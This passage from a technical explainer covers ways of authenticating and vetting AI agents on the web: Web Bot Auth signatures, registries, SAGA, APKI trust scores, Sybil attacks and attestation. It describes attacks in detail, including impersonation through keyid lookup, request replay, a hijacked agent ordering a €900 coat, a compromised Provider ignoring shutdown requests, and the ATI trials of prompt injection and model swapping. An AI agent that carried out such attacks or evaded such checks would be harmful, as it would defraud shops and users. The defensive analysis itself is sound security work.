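Because the identifier is the URL, the operator can rotate its key by publishing the new one next to the old one and removing the old one later.

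An operator can also point Signature-Agent at another kind of key file, at any path on a site. That file's URL is a weaker identifier than one at the fixed directory path, which is reserved for the owner of the domain. TLS confirms which host served the file, but on a host with many users, any of them might control the path.

Meunier and Major want sites to distinguish a request that fails the check from one they cannot check, for example because the operator's server is down. A site that can't reach the directory should keep the keys it has already saved. Otherwise an outage at the operator would invalidate its keys on every site at once.

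Without prior registration, the shop faces a new risk because its server has to fetch data from an address that a stranger chose. An attacker could name an address inside the shop's network, or a server that sends an endless file. The shop therefore has to block internal addresses and limit the time and size of each fetch. Meunier and Major also forbid the server from following redirects automatically.

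Small errors in rebuilding m make every signature fail. SeatGeek, a ticket seller, wrote its own checker for ChatGPT's signatures and had to fix several such errors. For instance, the checker assumed a fixed order of components and added a second pair of quotation marks around a value that already had them. SeatGeek found such mistakes by running real requests through Cloudflare's software and comparing the results. Most sites can avoid this work by leaving the check to the company that filters their traffic.

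### What a valid signature leaves open

A successful check ties the covered parts of the request to a key published at the operator's URL. The shop still doesn't know who runs operator.example or whether Ana asked for anything. It also can't tell whether an AI model is involved, because a simple script can use the same key, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

If the operator signs for all its customers with one key, the signature doesn't single out Ana's agent either. In *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), slides for an IETF meeting, Google asked for a way to tell an agent platform's users apart by pseudonym, so that a few bad users don't spoil access for everyone. Web Bot Auth has no such feature. Giving each customer a separate key would distinguish them, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person lets sites track that person.

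Web Bot Auth suits cloud-hosted agents better than local ones. The developers of an open-source agent can't ship a shared private key inside the program, since anyone who downloaded it could extract the key and sign as the agent. Each user could create their own key pair and publish the public key on a personal website, but few people have a website, and its address would identify the user to every shop the agent visits.

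#### Looking up keys by URL and keyid together

In step 3 the shop looked for a key under the operator's URL and the keyid together. Searching by keyid alone might seem enough, since no two keys have the same hash, but it would let an attacker impersonate any operator:

1. The attacker publishes her own public key at evil.example and sends the shop an honestly signed request from there. The shop fetches the key and saves it under its keyid.
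2. She then sends a second request, signed with the same key, in which Signature-Agent names https://operator.example.
3. The shop finds her keyid in its store, and the signature passes. It attributes the request to the operator.

The operator cannot notice the attack or stop it, even by changing its keys, because the shop never contacts the operator's directory. If the shop instead searches for the keyid and operator.example as a pair, it finds no entry for the attacker's keyid under that domain. It then fetches the operator's directory, doesn't find the attacker's key there, and refuses to attribute the request to the operator.

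#### Replaying a request

The signature on Ana's sample request covers the domain but not the method, the path or the body. TLS hides the headers from eavesdroppers on the network, but someone might copy them from a log or a compromised proxy. Until 14:01, that person can attach the three headers to a different request, such as a POST to /orders for a €900 coat. The shop rebuilds the same m, so the signature passes. The copied headers would not work at any other shop, because @authority would differ.

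The operator can limit the damage by covering more of the request with the signature. If it adds @method and @path, a thief can only repeat a GET of /coats. The thief could still change the search terms, because @path leaves out the query string, the part of an address after the question mark. Adding @target-uri covers the search terms too, but the signature then fails if a proxy reorders them. A signature that covers only the domain and the Signature-Agent entry still complies with the draft.

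A short signature lifetime also limits replay. According to Rijo, Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated signatures. The signature on the request that Willison captured from ChatGPT's agent was valid for an hour, but it covered the method and path. It also included a nonce, a random value meant to be used once. A nonce prevents replay only if the site stores every value it receives until the signature expires and shares that record across all its servers. Meunier and Major leave this choice to the site.

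#### The body of the request

None of the standard components includes the request body. This gap is more serious for Ana's purchase, because her order would probably travel as a POST request whose body lists the coat, the price and the delivery address. To protect the body, an agent has to hash it, send the hash in the Content-Digest header and sign that header. The shop then checks that the hash matches the body.

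Meunier and Major don't require a body hash, because most automated requests are GETs without a body. Requiring one would also force agents to hold a large upload in memory until they had computed the hash, instead of sending it piece by piece. If the shop needs more of an order signed, it can refuse the order with a 403 response that lists the components it wants, and the agent can sign again and resend. A sensible shop might accept the minimum for browsing and require the method, path, body hash and a nonce at the checkout.

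#### Authorisation and delegation

Even a signature over the whole order would not prove that Ana had agreed to €900. Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of the protocol, which is meant to let a site recognise a party it has dealt with before. They also require it to work between parties with no earlier relationship and to stay simple for both. To check a permission, the shop would also have to know whose permission counts and what it allows.

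Ana's agent might use a remote browser, which another company runs in the cloud. The agent signs its request, and the browser company adds a second signature that covers the first. The shop can then verify that the browser company passed on a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the company to act for it. Meunier and Major expect a separate specification to deal with delegation.

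### Who signs requests so far

Cloudflare has used the signatures in its programme for verified bots since 1 July 2025. On 28 August it added a category for agents that individual users direct. The first four members were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the remote-browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser (Lee, *The age of agents*). The protocol itself requires no registration, but operators have to register their key directory with Cloudflare before it treats their traffic as verified. In practice, then, they register once with a company that guards many sites.

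ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI now calls ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser, was already signing its requests when Willison tested it on 4 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser signs each outbound request under the identity https://chatgpt.com. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host or protect websites, check the signatures automatically. The browser couldn't sign in to sites or make payments at launch, so it has mostly signed requests to read and search.

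Amazon offers signing to developers who build agents on its cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) announced the feature in October for nine AWS regions. Developers must turn it on, and AWS warns in *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* that sites may still block or slow down signed traffic. Rijo reports that the service signs with its own key and that keys for individual customers are planned. Until then, a site can tell that a request came from AgentCore but not which developer's agent sent it.

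On 4 May 2026, Google published *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, which explains how to check the signatures on its agents' requests. It covers some AI agents that Google hosts, and only some of their requests are signed, so Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses, domain records and user-agent strings. Google also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer a request before checking its signature, then penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. That may be acceptable for a catalogue page, but blocking later requests doesn't recover goods that a shop has already shipped on a forged one.

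Meta seems to have begun signing requests around 12 October 2026, about a month after it launched Muse. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed signatures on requests from Muse and from one of Meta's search crawlers. Meta had not announced the change, and its public documentation still described only checks of network addresses. Segura called the number of signed requests relatively small and gave no percentage.

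Few measurements of adoption exist. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that one of 30 agents, ChatGPT's, signs its requests. That figure counts products rather than traffic, and it predates the signatures from Google and Meta. Segura's observation comes from the sites that DataDome protects. Together they suggest that several of the largest operators have adopted signing, but that many requests still reach sites unsigned. A missing signature is weak evidence about a visitor, since people's browsers don't sign requests either, and even an operator that has adopted signing may leave most of its requests unsigned.

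### The cost of post-quantum signatures

ChatGPT's agent signs its requests with Ed25519, a signature scheme with very small keys and signatures. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could compute an Ed25519 private key from the public key, which operators publish for anyone to fetch. The main replacement is ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST published as FIPS 204 in August 2024. It comes in three strengths and relies on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to be hard for quantum computers to solve.

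New results on lattice problems prompted NIST to review its standards. In *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, published on 3 December 2026, NIST said it remained confident in them. The standard is therefore available, but its signatures are about 40 to 70 times as large as Ed25519's.

HTTP headers carry text, so the agent has to encode the signature in base64, which uses four characters for every three bytes. A 64-byte Ed25519 signature becomes 88 characters, and the smallest ML-DSA signature, at 2,420 bytes, becomes 3,228. The size of the public key doesn't affect the size of the request, because the site fetches the key separately and the keyid is a hash of fixed length.

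When Ana's agent and the remote browser both sign a request, each signature covers the method, domain and path, and the browser's also covers the agent's signature headers. With short example domains, the three headers contain 576 bytes of names, URLs and parameters, excluding the two signatures. The total is 576 + 2 × 88 = 752 bytes with Ed25519 and 576 + 2 × 3,228 = 7,032 bytes with the smallest ML-DSA signatures.

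| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signature as text (characters) | All three headers with two signatures (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 88 | 752 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,228 | 7,032 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 4,412 | 9,400 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 6,172 | 12,920 |

If loading one page of the shop takes a hundred signed requests, the headers grow from about 75 kilobytes to about 700 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44. With ML-DSA-65, each request's Signature header alone would be 8,855 bytes. The web servers Apache and nginx accept about 8,190 bytes per header by default, which means many sites would reject the request until someone raised the limit.

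Compression does little to reduce the data that signatures add to each request. When a browser sends the same header value repeatedly over one connection, current versions of HTTP can replace the later copies with a short reference. A fresh signature is different each time, so the agent has to send it in full. Larger signatures would give operators more reason to reuse one signature for many requests, but anyone who copied it could then use it like a bearer token until it expired.

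A safer way to reduce the overhead is to check one signature and then issue a session token for later requests. Meunier and Major allow this but warn that someone could steal the token. They advise that it should not outlast the original signature or permit anything the signature didn't cover. The shop could let Ana's agent browse with such a token and ask for a new signature at the checkout, so only a few requests would carry the extra kilobytes.

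Operators have some time to replace Ed25519, because an attacker can't use a recorded signature once it has expired. Encrypted traffic is more urgent, since an attacker who records it today may be able to read it once quantum computers are good enough. Operators still need to replace Ed25519 before anyone can forge its signatures, and sites then have to stop accepting the old keys. The standards first need to add a post-quantum scheme, because Web Bot Auth directories may list only algorithms from the official registry for HTTP Message Signatures, and the registry's original entries, from February 2024, don't include one.

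## Who vouches for an agent

A valid signature shows the shop that Ana's request came from whoever controls operator.example, but that could be a well-run company or a fraudster who registered the domain this morning.

Website certificates leave the same gap, since they confirm control of a domain, not the honesty of the shop behind it. Shoppers may rely instead on reviews or a brand they know, and many count on their card company to refund a bad purchase. A shop judging a visiting agent has little of this to go on and must decide in a fraction of a second.

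The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* working group charter puts "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots" out of scope, so somebody else has to give the shop a reason to trust operator.example. Candidates include the company that filters the shop's traffic, the keeper of a public list, a central service that registers agents, and the authority that issues the agent's certificate.

### Approval by a filtering company

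Cloudflare vets operators on behalf of the sites it protects. In August 2025 it introduced a category for user-directed agents, called signed agents. According to Lee, the category admitted only agents that complied with a Cloudflare policy. Cloudflare merged it into its larger programme for verified bots on 1 July 2026.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for approving a bot. The operator must identify the bot honestly, with a Web Bot Auth signature or an older method such as a published list of addresses. The bot must also not abuse its access, which means obeying robots.txt, keeping to a reasonable request rate, and having no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

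Ana's operator would apply through an online form. The operator would declare that its software acts for users and completes checkouts, which Cloudflare labels "Agent" and "Transact", and that it is an intermediary, because many customers direct the agent. A search crawler that only its owner can run gets the label "Direct" instead. If Cloudflare approved the application, a shop behind Cloudflare could recognise Ana's agent as verified the first time it visited.

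This approval is better evidence of the operator's identity than of its conduct. In August 2026 Cloudflare automated most of the review, because yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* lists automatic checks for whether the bot duplicates one already in the directory, whether its user-agent pattern is specific enough, and whether its claimed proof of identity works. A new operator also has no past conduct to examine. On the day of approval, then, the shop knows that Ana's operator is identifiable and that Cloudflare hasn't caught it misbehaving.

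An operator can lose its trusted status in the programme if, for example, its traffic doesn't match its declared purpose or it leaves a vulnerability unpatched. After repeated violations, Cloudflare may also remove every bot the organisation runs. More than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare, and Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, call the loss of trusted status across them "a deterrent with teeth".

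Ana's agent could be verified and still fail to load a product page, however, because approval doesn't guarantee entry. Cloudflare used to let verified bots in by default, but since July 2026 it has let them in only if the site allows their category. It still blocks unverified bots by default. Lee and Becker also announced that, from 15 September, domains new to Cloudflare would block agents by default on pages with advertisements.

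The shop also has to decide whether to trust Ana, whom Cloudflare has not vetted. Cloudflare calls this problem transitive trust, because a site may trust an intermediary without trusting everyone who uses it. The company is experimenting with an existing HTTP header, Forwarded, in which the intermediary names the party behind a request. The shop would have to trust the intermediary to name that party correctly.

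### Published cards and registries

An operator can also describe itself. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a Signature Agent Card, a small public file that works like a business card for a bot. In the June 2026 version of this draft, the card for Ana's agent could look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://operator.example/agent",
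  "client_name": "Example Shopping Agent",
  "contacts": ["mailto:abuse@operator.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://operator.example/.well-known/
               http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "rfc9309-compliance": ["User-Agent", "Disallow"],
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
  }
}
```

The client_id is the card's own address, and jwks_uri is where the operator publishes its keys. The value "fetcher" means a user starts each request. The last two lines give the robots.txt rules the agent follows and the number of requests per second a site should expect.

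The shop finds the card's address in the Signature-Agent header and fetches the card. It must refuse redirects and confirm that the client_id inside the card matches the address exactly, so a copy of the card on another site won't pass. These checks establish who published the card, but the operator could have put false statements in it. Nearly every field is optional, and a card with only one field can be valid.

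Even a self-written card has some use. It gives the shop an address for complaints, and the shop can test some of the claims itself. If the operator promises at most five requests per second and sends 500, the shop knows the operator has broken its published terms.

The shop can consult a registry for an outside opinion. In this proposal, a registry is a plain list of card addresses. According to Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025), anyone can compile one and host it on GitHub or send it as an email attachment. Cloudflare publishes its own list of trusted bots in this format, so shops that use another filtering company can import it. A trade association of clothing shops could also keep a list, and the shop could combine several.

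If Ana's operator is on the association's list, the shop learns only that the association included it. The format has no field for the reason, the date of the last check or a grade, so the shop has to know the association's admission rules. If no list includes the operator, the shop can't tell whether the operator is a fraud or a newcomer. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that someone may enter another party's details in a registry, and they require anyone who reads a signed card to check its signature.

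### A central provider: SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built and tested a system in which a central service, the Provider, registers people and their agents and decides which agents may contact each other. They designed it for agents on personal devices, such as two calendar agents arranging a meeting. To use it for the coat, the shop would have to run an agent of its own and register it with the same Provider as Ana's:

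1. Ana creates a signing key pair and obtains a certificate that links the public key to her email address. She opens an account with the Provider, which asks an outside identity service to confirm that she is a real person.
2. She registers her agent under a name such as ana@mail.example:shopper. She signs its network address and its public keys, one of which is a long-term key for access control. The Provider checks her signature and adds its own.
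3. The shop registers its sales agent in the same way. It uploads a batch of public one-time keys and a contact policy, which states who may contact the sales agent and how many one-time keys each caller may have.
4. Ana's agent asks the Provider for access to the shop. The Provider checks the shop's policy, hands over one of the shop's one-time keys and reduces the agent's remaining allowance by one.
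5. The two agents connect by mutual TLS. Ana's agent sends the one-time key and its own details, which the Provider has signed. Each side then computes the same secret key K.
6. The shop creates an access token, encrypts it with K and sends it to Ana's agent. The token contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests, and the agent's public access-control key.
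7. Ana's agent attaches the token to every request. The shop confirms that the token belongs to this agent, hasn't expired and has requests left. When it runs out, the agent goes back to the Provider for another one-time key.

The key K comes from Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Ana's agent has a long-term secret number x and a public key g^x, computed modulo a large prime. The shop's one-time key has a secret part y and a public part g^y. The agent computes (g^y)^x and the shop computes (g^x)^y. Both results equal g^(xy), from which each side derives K. The Provider has seen only g^x and g^y, and it can't feasibly compute K from them.

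A contact policy consists of patterns. The rule "*@company.com:calendar_agent" with a budget of 10, for example, gives each calendar agent at that company ten one-time keys. If several rules match, the most specific one applies, and a budget of −1 blocks the caller. These rules work well for someone who knows roughly who will call. A shop that serves the public would need a pattern that matches everyone, so its policy would do no vetting until the shop blocked a particular agent. The shop does gain the Provider's assurance that a real person is accountable for each agent.

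#### What SAGA protects against, and what it costs

The threat model covers malicious agents that register normally, honest agents that an attacker takes over, agents that copy themselves or share their keys, and people who try to create many identities. It assumes that the Provider follows the protocol but may study the data it sees. It also assumes that the outside identity check works and that attackers can't steal secret keys from honest users. Every agent needs a public network address, which most home computers lack.

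Syros and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack against the system. The system stopped seven, including attacks that used a stolen token, used an expired token or impersonated another agent. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token and could use it until it expired or reached its request limit. The hijacked checkout subagent that orders a €900 coat is an example of this eighth kind, because the token limits the number of requests but not the price.

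The system adds little delay. If Q is the number of requests that one token allows, RTT the time for a message to reach the Provider and return, and t the time for the cryptography, then m requests cost

(RTT + t) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Syros and colleagues measured t at 7 milliseconds. If a round trip takes 150 milliseconds, 100 requests with Q = 10 cost 1.57 seconds in total, or about 16 milliseconds each. Setting Q to 100 would cut the total to 0.157 seconds, but a hijacked agent could then send 100 requests before it had to ask the Provider again. In trials with agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider in the western United States, the extra 0.165 seconds came to less than 0.6% of the time each task took. Almost all the rest was the language model's own work.

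The bigger drawback is dependence on the Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls the Provider can admit users without an identity check, hand out extra one-time keys and ignore an owner's request to shut down an agent. Spreading the Provider over several machines that must agree on every decision prevents this, but throughput falls to about 1% of the original for the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps about 95% of the throughput, and sending it test requests keeps about 85%, but these two methods only detect an attack and may do so after it has done damage.

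SAGA also has no protocol for dealings between two Providers. If Ana and the shop had registered with different ones, neither Provider could vouch for her agent at the shop.

### Trust scores inside the certificate

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, would put evidence of trustworthiness in the certificate itself. This is an April 2026 draft with an expiry date of 10 October. A root authority certifies an authority at each organisation, which in turn issues certificates to that organisation's agents. An agent's certificate lasts one hour by default. It uses the same format as a website's certificate, with five new fields:

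- AgentTrustScore gives a score from 0 to 100.
- AgentCapabilities lists the tools the agent may use, with spending and request limits.
- AgentDelegation identifies the parent agent and how much further the authority may pass.
- AgentProvenance names the model, its version and the software around it.
- AgentBehaviouralAttestation records who verified the declared capabilities, which may be nobody but the operator.

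The score falls over time unless the agent keeps behaving well. If the authority last computed it as s and it drops d points an hour, then after h hours it is max(0, s − d × h). Suppose Ana's agent had 82 points at noon and loses two an hour. At 14:00 it has 78. Sharif allows financial operations only in the top tier, which starts at 80 points, so a shop that followed his tiers would refuse the order even though nothing had gone wrong since noon.

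The capabilities field could hold Ana's limit of €150, and a shop that read it would refuse to sell the €900 coat. But Sharif recommends marking the field as non-critical, which lets software that doesn't recognise it ignore it. This makes the certificates easier to introduce, but a shop with older software would accept the certificate and overlook the limit.

#### Who computes the score

In this design, Ana's operator runs the authority that issues the certificate and computes the score, so the operator grades its own agents. Shops are supposed to report what happened. A successful operation adds between 0.5 and 2 points, and a policy violation subtracts between 10 and 25. Sharif leaves the reporting protocol to a later document. Outsiders could use public logs to see which certificates an authority had issued, but not whether it had ignored complaints.

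The point values are also lenient toward a fast agent. It can make up for the worst policy violation with 13 to 50 successful operations, which might take a few minutes if catalogue searches count. A lower score doesn't take effect at once, because the old certificate stays valid until it expires, even after the authority issues a replacement. An agent that has dropped from 85 points to 65 can therefore keep showing the 85 until then.

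#### Whether a score carries over

A high score earned elsewhere may be of little use to the shop. An agent that has looked up a thousand library books without trouble hasn't shown that it can buy the right coat. Two authorities may also calculate their scores differently, and the field that names the method is optional. Sharif's draft provides for mapping scores from one organisation to another, which can adjust the scale but can't make up for missing evidence about purchases.

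Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, carry over less information. A site that already knows a person from logins or purchases vouches for them by issuing anonymous tokens, which the person's agent presents to other sites. A bookshop that has served Ana for years could vouch for her at the coat shop this way. The two shops wouldn't need a common scale, but the coat shop would still have to decide whose tokens to accept. A token also reflects the bookshop's experience with Ana, and her agent would still hold the token if a malicious page hijacked the agent.

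### Cheap new identities

An operator that can replace an identity that has a bad reputation can also create extra identities to vouch for the new one. Posing as many separate parties is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent that registers identities A, B and C and has all three praise a fourth, D. A shop that looks up D sees praise from three seemingly separate partners, though the same agent controls all four identities.

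Security researchers counted more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly 88 agents per person. People may have harmless reasons for running many agents, but a reputation system that gave each agent one vote would let some people vote dozens of times.

John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that no open network can reliably prevent this without a central authority. A participant who meets two strangers online has two ways to find out whether they are really separate:

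- It can test them directly, by giving both a task that would keep one computer fully busy. But someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests don't all run at the same moment, one computer can take them in turn and pass as any number.
- It can ask identities it has already accepted. But once enough false identities have got in, they can vouch for more.

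Douceur concluded that a network without an authority is safe only under unrealistic assumptions, such as participants having nearly equal resources. AI agents' resources are far from equal, so a test hard enough to strain a data centre would shut out every agent that runs on a laptop.

An authority helps only if it ties each identity to something that is hard to obtain twice. The four schemes differ in what a banned operator would need for a fresh start:

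| Scheme | What the operator needs to return | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's approval | A new domain, new keys and a new application | Cloudflare has to recognise the applicant |
| Cards and registries | A new domain and a new card | A curator has to decline to list it, and the shop has to refuse unlisted agents |
| SAGA | An account in another person's name | The outside identity check |
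| APKI | A new agent certificate, which it can issue itself, or a new organisation if the root authority has barred the old one | The root authority's checks on organisations |

SAGA has the strongest barrier, but only because it assumes that the identity check works. One verified person can also register many agents, and the Provider counts one-time keys separately for each agent. If the shop's policy admits everyone and allows each agent ten keys, a person with 50 agents gets 500.

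Reid and colleagues recommend at most one root credential per person, with every agent tied to an accountable person or organisation. A reputation system could then discount praise from a single source. They acknowledge that the usual proofs, such as a phone number or credit card, depend on an earlier identity check and don't scale easily. Language models also give praise too much weight when they summarise reviews. As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues had found no working reputation system that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for this bias.

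Without such a system, the shop can treat every unknown identity as a possible repeat offender. It might accept only small, prepaid orders from new operators, so that an offender gains less by returning under a new name. Honest newcomers would face the same restrictions, which would give them a strong reason to seek approval from a company that many shops already trust.

### The dispute over gatekeeping

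Critics object to how much power this gives the approving company. Agent Community's August 2025 essay *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the signatures but argues that Cloudflare has put itself in charge of both judging which agents are good and letting them in. New and niche agents start at a disadvantage if the only widely accepted sign of good standing is a place on one company's list. The essay also objects to a minimum traffic requirement. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, which a new operator might struggle to reach while sites were blocking it, but the current policy lists no such minimum.

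Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* raises a similar concern about Cloudflare's block list for AI bots. Individual sites have always been able to turn crawlers away, but previously no single company could block one from much of the web. Cloudflare also has AI products, so it could have a reason to list a rival or a partner's competitor. The article presents this as a risk and doesn't report a case of it happening.

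Cloudflare replies that it builds on open standards, that site owners choose their own partners, and that it is "one option, not the whole stack". Site owners can overrule Cloudflare's settings, and anyone can publish a competing registry. An intermediary is also useful in practice, because a small clothing shop can't investigate the operator of every agent that visits, and a list that admitted everybody wouldn't help it. Agent Community concedes that this curation is quality control for paying customers, but says it is also gatekeeping for the wider web.

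The two sides largely agree on the facts. Removal deters bad operators because it affects a fifth of the web's domains, and a mistaken or self-interested removal would be just as damaging. Open standards only partly answer the critics, because many small shops probably keep the default settings, under which Cloudflare blocks unverified bots. Since August 2026, operators have been able to see why Cloudflare rejected them and apply again. Laxman describes no appeal to anyone outside the company and gives no acceptance rate. Figures on who gets rejected and an independent appeal would answer the criticism better than another open format.

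People who run their own agents may fare worst. Lee and Becker accept that their system may not work for anyone who can't "afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy. If Ana ran OpenClaw on her laptop, she would have no company to apply on her behalf, and an entry in a public directory would identify her to every site.

### No Let's Encrypt for agents

A public issuer could reduce the dependence on any one company. Websites have had one since Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, which helped make HTTPS nearly universal. Reid and colleagues found in August 2026 that agents have no equivalent. Standards for signed statements about an agent are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues such statements. Companies can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, which leaves self-hosted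 agents without an issuer. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body might take on the task with government funding, but none had done so.

Let's Encrypt can work automatically and for free because it only checks whether the applicant controls a domain. An issuer of agent credentials that checked only this would add little to Web Bot Auth, which already ties a request to a domain. To tell the shop who is responsible for Ana's agent, the issuer would have to verify a person or a company, which takes documents and often money. To say whether the agent behaves well, it would need reports from many platforms and a way to judge which are true.

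## Checking what is running behind the key

An issuer that collected such reports would learn how an agent behaved in the past, but Ana's operator can change the agent afterward and keep using the same certificate.

The shop's signature check gives the same answer whatever software produced the signature. Suppose that at noon the operator moves Ana's agent to a cheaper model, gives it a tool for sending email, and adds a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any request from Ana. At 14:00 the agent signs with the same key, and the shop's check still passes.

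Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls the change of tools "silent capability escalation". In Zhou's example, an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials stay valid. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, point out that someone who steals the agent's key can run an entirely different program and sign its output as the agent's.

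### Who measures, who signs and who compares

Attestation is signed evidence about what software, model or configuration is running. To produce it, a component measures the agent, usually by hashing its files or settings, and signs the result. The shop then compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash of an approved version.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) applies the IETF's names for these roles to agents. The attester is the machine that supplies the evidence, the verifier assesses that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The shop is the relying party. It could also act as verifier, or leave that job to the company that filters its traffic.

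The report contains a hash of the system prompt in use, which the verifier compares with the hash of the approved prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for hardware-based reports. The signature must trace back to a chip maker that the relying party trusts, the measurement must match the reference value, and the report must include a random number that the relying party has just sent, so that an old report cannot be reused.

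Adding a single comma to the prompt changes the hash, so the comparison detects any change but can't show whether the change matters. The comparison is also less useful if the operator measures its own agent, signs the report and chooses the reference value, because the shop then learns only that the operator's account is consistent.

General standards for this kind of check exist. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), the IETF published an architecture in January 2023 and a token format for evidence, the Entity Attestation Token, in 2025. Two drafts on how to express a verifier's verdict were still in progress in May 2026.

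### The five planes of ATI

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combine attestation with other checks for agents that work across organisations. A reference monitor, which is a checkpoint outside the agent's model, applies five groups of checks that they call planes:

1. Identity: each agent has a key pair, and its identifier is the SHA-256 hash of the public key. The monitor refuses a request without a valid signature.
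2. Trust: the monitor checks who issued the agent's certificate, whether it has expired, whether it names the key that signed the request, and whether the sender's organisation is still a partner.
3. Attestation: before the agent's model runs, the monitor compares the model, an approved tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values.
4. Policy: the monitor checks every database read and write. It refuses writes to another organisation's records, repeats of a completed transaction, and bulk reads from a sensitive office.
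5. Accountability: the monitor logs each allowed action with the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's inputs. Each entry is signed and includes the hash of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain.

Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, and none ranks above the others. A name constraint lets each authority certify only its own organisation's agents. If Organisation 1's authority signs a certificate for an agent of Organisation 2, the monitor rejects it, even though both organisations are members. An attacker who took over one authority could therefore create false agents only for that organisation.

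This design needs no central provider like SAGA's, but partners must exchange their authorities' public keys before the first request. Ana's operator and the shop have never exchanged these keys. ATI also leaves out key rotation, which would change its hash-based identifiers.

### How ATI performed

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that acted as university offices such as admissions and financial aid. The agents used six software frameworks. The attack trials involved only two of the organisations.

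The test covered 14 attack scenarios. Each scenario had five wordings, and each wording ran three times on each of five models, for 75 trials per scenario. Five judge models then voted on whether the system had stopped the attack. They agreed on 96% of their votes, although four of the five were also among the models being tested.

Nguyen and Husain call the share of attacks stopped "containment". It was 43% with no defence and rose as they added planes, to 49% with Identity, 61% with Trust, 76% with Attestation and 84% with Policy. Some of these figures include inferred values, because they ran three of the attacks only with no defence and with the plane meant to stop them. Across the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, containment rose from 40% to 80%.

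| Attack | Plane meant to stop it | Stopped before that plane | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key | Identity | 20% | 100% |
| Stolen or forged certificate | Trust | 56% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | Trust | 37% | 93% |
| Expired certificate | Trust | 54% | 100% |
| Authority vouching for another organisation | Trust | 75% | 100% |
| Replaced model | Attestation | 0% | 100% |
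| Replaced tool | Attestation | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | Attestation | 27% | 100% |
| Repeated transaction | Policy | 15% | 75% |
| Write to another organisation's records | Policy | 16% | 71% |

Many attacks failed even before the relevant plane was switched on, because the agent's model refused an obviously harmful request. The model swap is the best argument for attestation, because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did its job and nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap.

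The Policy plane's gains are smaller because its rules match particular calls. For example, some models leave the transaction number out of the record, so the monitor can't detect a repeat.

No plane fully blocks the other four attacks. With every plane on, containment was 81% for a dishonest employee's bulk export, 67% for a hijacked office agent and 32% for collusion, in which one request combines private data from two offices. ATI flags collusion for review because a legitimate task can look the same. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, containment was 51% with no defence and 52% with every plane on.

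The checks took about 174 microseconds per request. Ordinary tasks succeeded 92% of the time with ATI and 91% without it.

### What the ATI test leaves open

The perfect scores for attestation show that the comparison works when the monitor receives true values. The monitor ran in the same process as the agent and read the values directly, so nobody could falsify them during the test. The monitor did not measure the program files, the operating system or the machine. Someone who controlled the host could run one model and report another.

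The measurements were also coarse. The monitor identified the tool by its module and function name, so altered code under the same name would probably pass. Some of the test models, such as Claude 3 Haiku, run only on servers that their makers choose, so the monitor could only have compared the model's name, not its weights (the numbers that determine its answers).

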